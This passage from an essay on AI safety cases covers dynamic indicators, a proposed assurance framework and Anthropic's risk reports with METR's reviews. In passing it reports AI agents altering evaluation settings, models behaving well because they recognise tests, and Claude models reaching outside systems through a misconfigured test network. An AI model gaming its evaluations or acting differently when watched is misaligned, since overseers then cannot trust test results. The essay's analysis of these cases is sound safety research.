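Any confidence figure also goes out of date once something changes. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues adapt a method used for self-driving cars. They attach indicators to the claims in a safety case, and when an indicator crosses its limit, software flags the claim for people to review. They demonstrate the method on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. Revision is only semi-automatic because people still have to repair the argument.

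For Heron, an indicator could track the best score that anyone has published for an agent built on the model:

```python
LIMIT = 0.30     # apprentices' average score
MARGIN = 0.05

def claim_status(best_known_score):
    if best_known_score >= LIMIT - MARGIN:
        return "reopen"
    return "supported"
```

Heron's best score at release is 18%, and the claim holds. Three months later, a hobbyist publishes an agent that scores 27% by giving Heron better tools. This reopens the claim, and the team follows the links in the case to the eighth premise, that testers had elicited the model's best performance.

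Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. The company then judged the risks from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had previously assessed. If the gap left some traffic unscreened, a daily count of screened and unscreened requests could have revealed it within a day.

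However, an indicator can mislead if its data are incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. A later scan of some 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Until August, an indicator that counted incidents would have shown three, with no sign that anything was wrong.

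### Formal Safety Assertions

Zhao proposes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that software assemble the safety case as well. In the Composable Assurance Framework, every test result becomes a "Formal Safety Assertion", a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field holds a hash of the tested file, which ties the result to one version. The framework then uses rules to calculate how combining or changing components affects the values.

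Zhao's example is a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates a new value:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

The software can also mark a result as invalid if something the result depends on has failed. For example, a good retrieval score is invalid if the training run did not converge. When one file changes, the software rechecks only what depends on that file.

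After release, a monitoring service finds that the share of answers with factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. This is above the 3% limit, so the engineers get an alert. It is also above 4%, so the system automatically restores the previous version.

The framework is more a design than a tested system. The abstract mentions a prototype, and the paper gives a data format, short code samples and this walk-through, whose figures are illustrative. Zhao doesn't report how often the framework stopped a bad release or how long its checks took on a real project, and the walk-through never shows the deployment gate blocking anything.

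Some of the rules also need work. The average of 0.92 is taken over the documents, so it can differ from the accuracy of the material users receive. If 60% of their questions concern the new documents, that accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.86. Zhao suggests taking the lower score as a conservative estimate for two models that vote, which gives 0.6 if their robustness scores are 0.8 and 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the same worst-case arithmetic used for the ten premises gives a success rate of 40%.

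The rule for "truthful" states that if the chatbot is truthful, then its data are accurate and its retrieval works. The software instead concludes that the chatbot is truthful once those two checks pass, which does not follow, because a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it. A theorem prover would have rejected that step without the missing premise.

The automatic rollback might not help either. Zhao attributes the extra errors to questions on topics that the documents cover poorly, and the previous version would probably do no better on them.

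For values that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a signed expert review, which makes the judgement visible. The release rule can require this review alongside the test scores.

All of these schemes assume that the test is intact, but in 2026 OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had changed evaluation settings.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Developers still write their safety arguments in prose. Anthropic's first, from October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and raises the estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

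Its misalignment argument has eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims, so it would be fairly easy to store in a format like SACM. Four lines of argument support the third claim, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two support the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

Independent lines of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. Suppose each line cuts the odds of misalignment by two-thirds. Starting from even odds, four independent lines bring the probability down to 1 in 82. If all four share a flaw, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, they may be worth no more than one line, which leaves the probability at 1 in 4. A checker could flag the jump from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely" as needing an explanation, but it couldn't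 determine how much the four lines overlap. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common "evaluation awareness" among the argument's limitations, and METR (2026) had raised the same concern in its March review of an earlier report.

METR's reviews are the best evidence of what an expert reader finds in these documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on models that automate research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from that evidence alone.

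In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and the conclusions didn't change. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used much more internal data, also accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

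A checker could have raised some of these criticisms.

| METR's criticism | What a checker could have done | What it would have left to people |
|---|---|---|
| The February report counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Recount the original answers | Nothing |
| The survey was too small | Calculate the margin of error | Whether staff can judge the question at all |
| The argument overlooked faster research short of full automation | Demand the premise that only full automation is dangerous | Whether that premise is true |
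| The low risk in August rested mainly on limited capabilities | Switch off the claims about alignment and safeguards, and see what survives | How much each claim deserves to count |
| Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested | Flag claims whose evidence is not public | What the withheld examples show |
| The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | Very little | Nearly all of it |
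| The models may have crossed the early-warning threshold | Compare an estimate with the threshold | The estimate |

Automation most clearly succeeds at catching the miscounted answer, and accounting for the survey's size is nearly as easy. If 20 employees answer a question and none says yes, the true share of people who would say yes could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a program can print that upper limit next to the zero.

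The fourth row would have been more valuable. Rushby's switches would show which claims the conclusion depends on. If the conclusion of "low" still holds without the alignment claims but not without the claim about covert capabilities, the case will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic would know which indicator to watch.

The sixth row matters most, and automation does little to help with it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. A standard format for claims would fix the first problem, but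 the second needs better science, and presenting weak measurements in a well-organized safety case could make that problem harder to notice.

### York's criticism, and some replies

Safety engineers at the University of York object instead that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins and colleagues had faulted the cyber template for placing evidence directly under a claim, but their larger objection is to its timing. AI researchers mostly start the safety case when the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests.

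They want the safety case to begin before training, when a developer can still leave out data on dangerous chemistry or avoid a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They say that unless AI developers adopt such practices, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, proposes placing the case for a model inside a larger argument that is "balanced, integrated and grounded". One part weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. Another covers the whole system in which the model runs, including the people who oversee it. A third covers models trained for one purpose, and a fourth covers general-purpose models. The parts refer to each other. For example, the case for an AI system that advises on treating sepsis includes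 the clinical claim that it won't recommend blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients whose blood pressure is already high. That claim links to the technical claim that training penalised such advice.

Alignment researchers have answered the demand for a fuller case in several ways, mostly before York's criticism appeared. Goemans and colleagues wrote that a complete case covering all of a frontier model's risks over its whole life didn't seem feasible with the science of the time, but that partial templates could serve as building blocks. They also expected later cases to cover decisions about training. Anthropic's August report goes some way in this direction, with claims about its training processes and the monitoring of models inside the company.

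Others doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues say this objection is based on a misreading of British military practice, because the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing equipment until it leaves service. Both replies describe safety cases done well, a standard the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to meet.

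York's strongest argument, made by Habli and colleagues, is that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own, because harm also requires a setting, such as a user with hostile intentions and the necessary materials. A developer might answer that it must decide whether to release a model without knowing most of the settings, and that the cyber template does at least specify an attacker and a target. But the four incidents in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems support York's argument. All four happened in tests built by the same partner company, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected it to the internet. A safety case for the model alone might not mention the test network, but one for the whole system would have to claim that the network was closed. A program could have tested that claim before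 every run by trying to open an outside web page.
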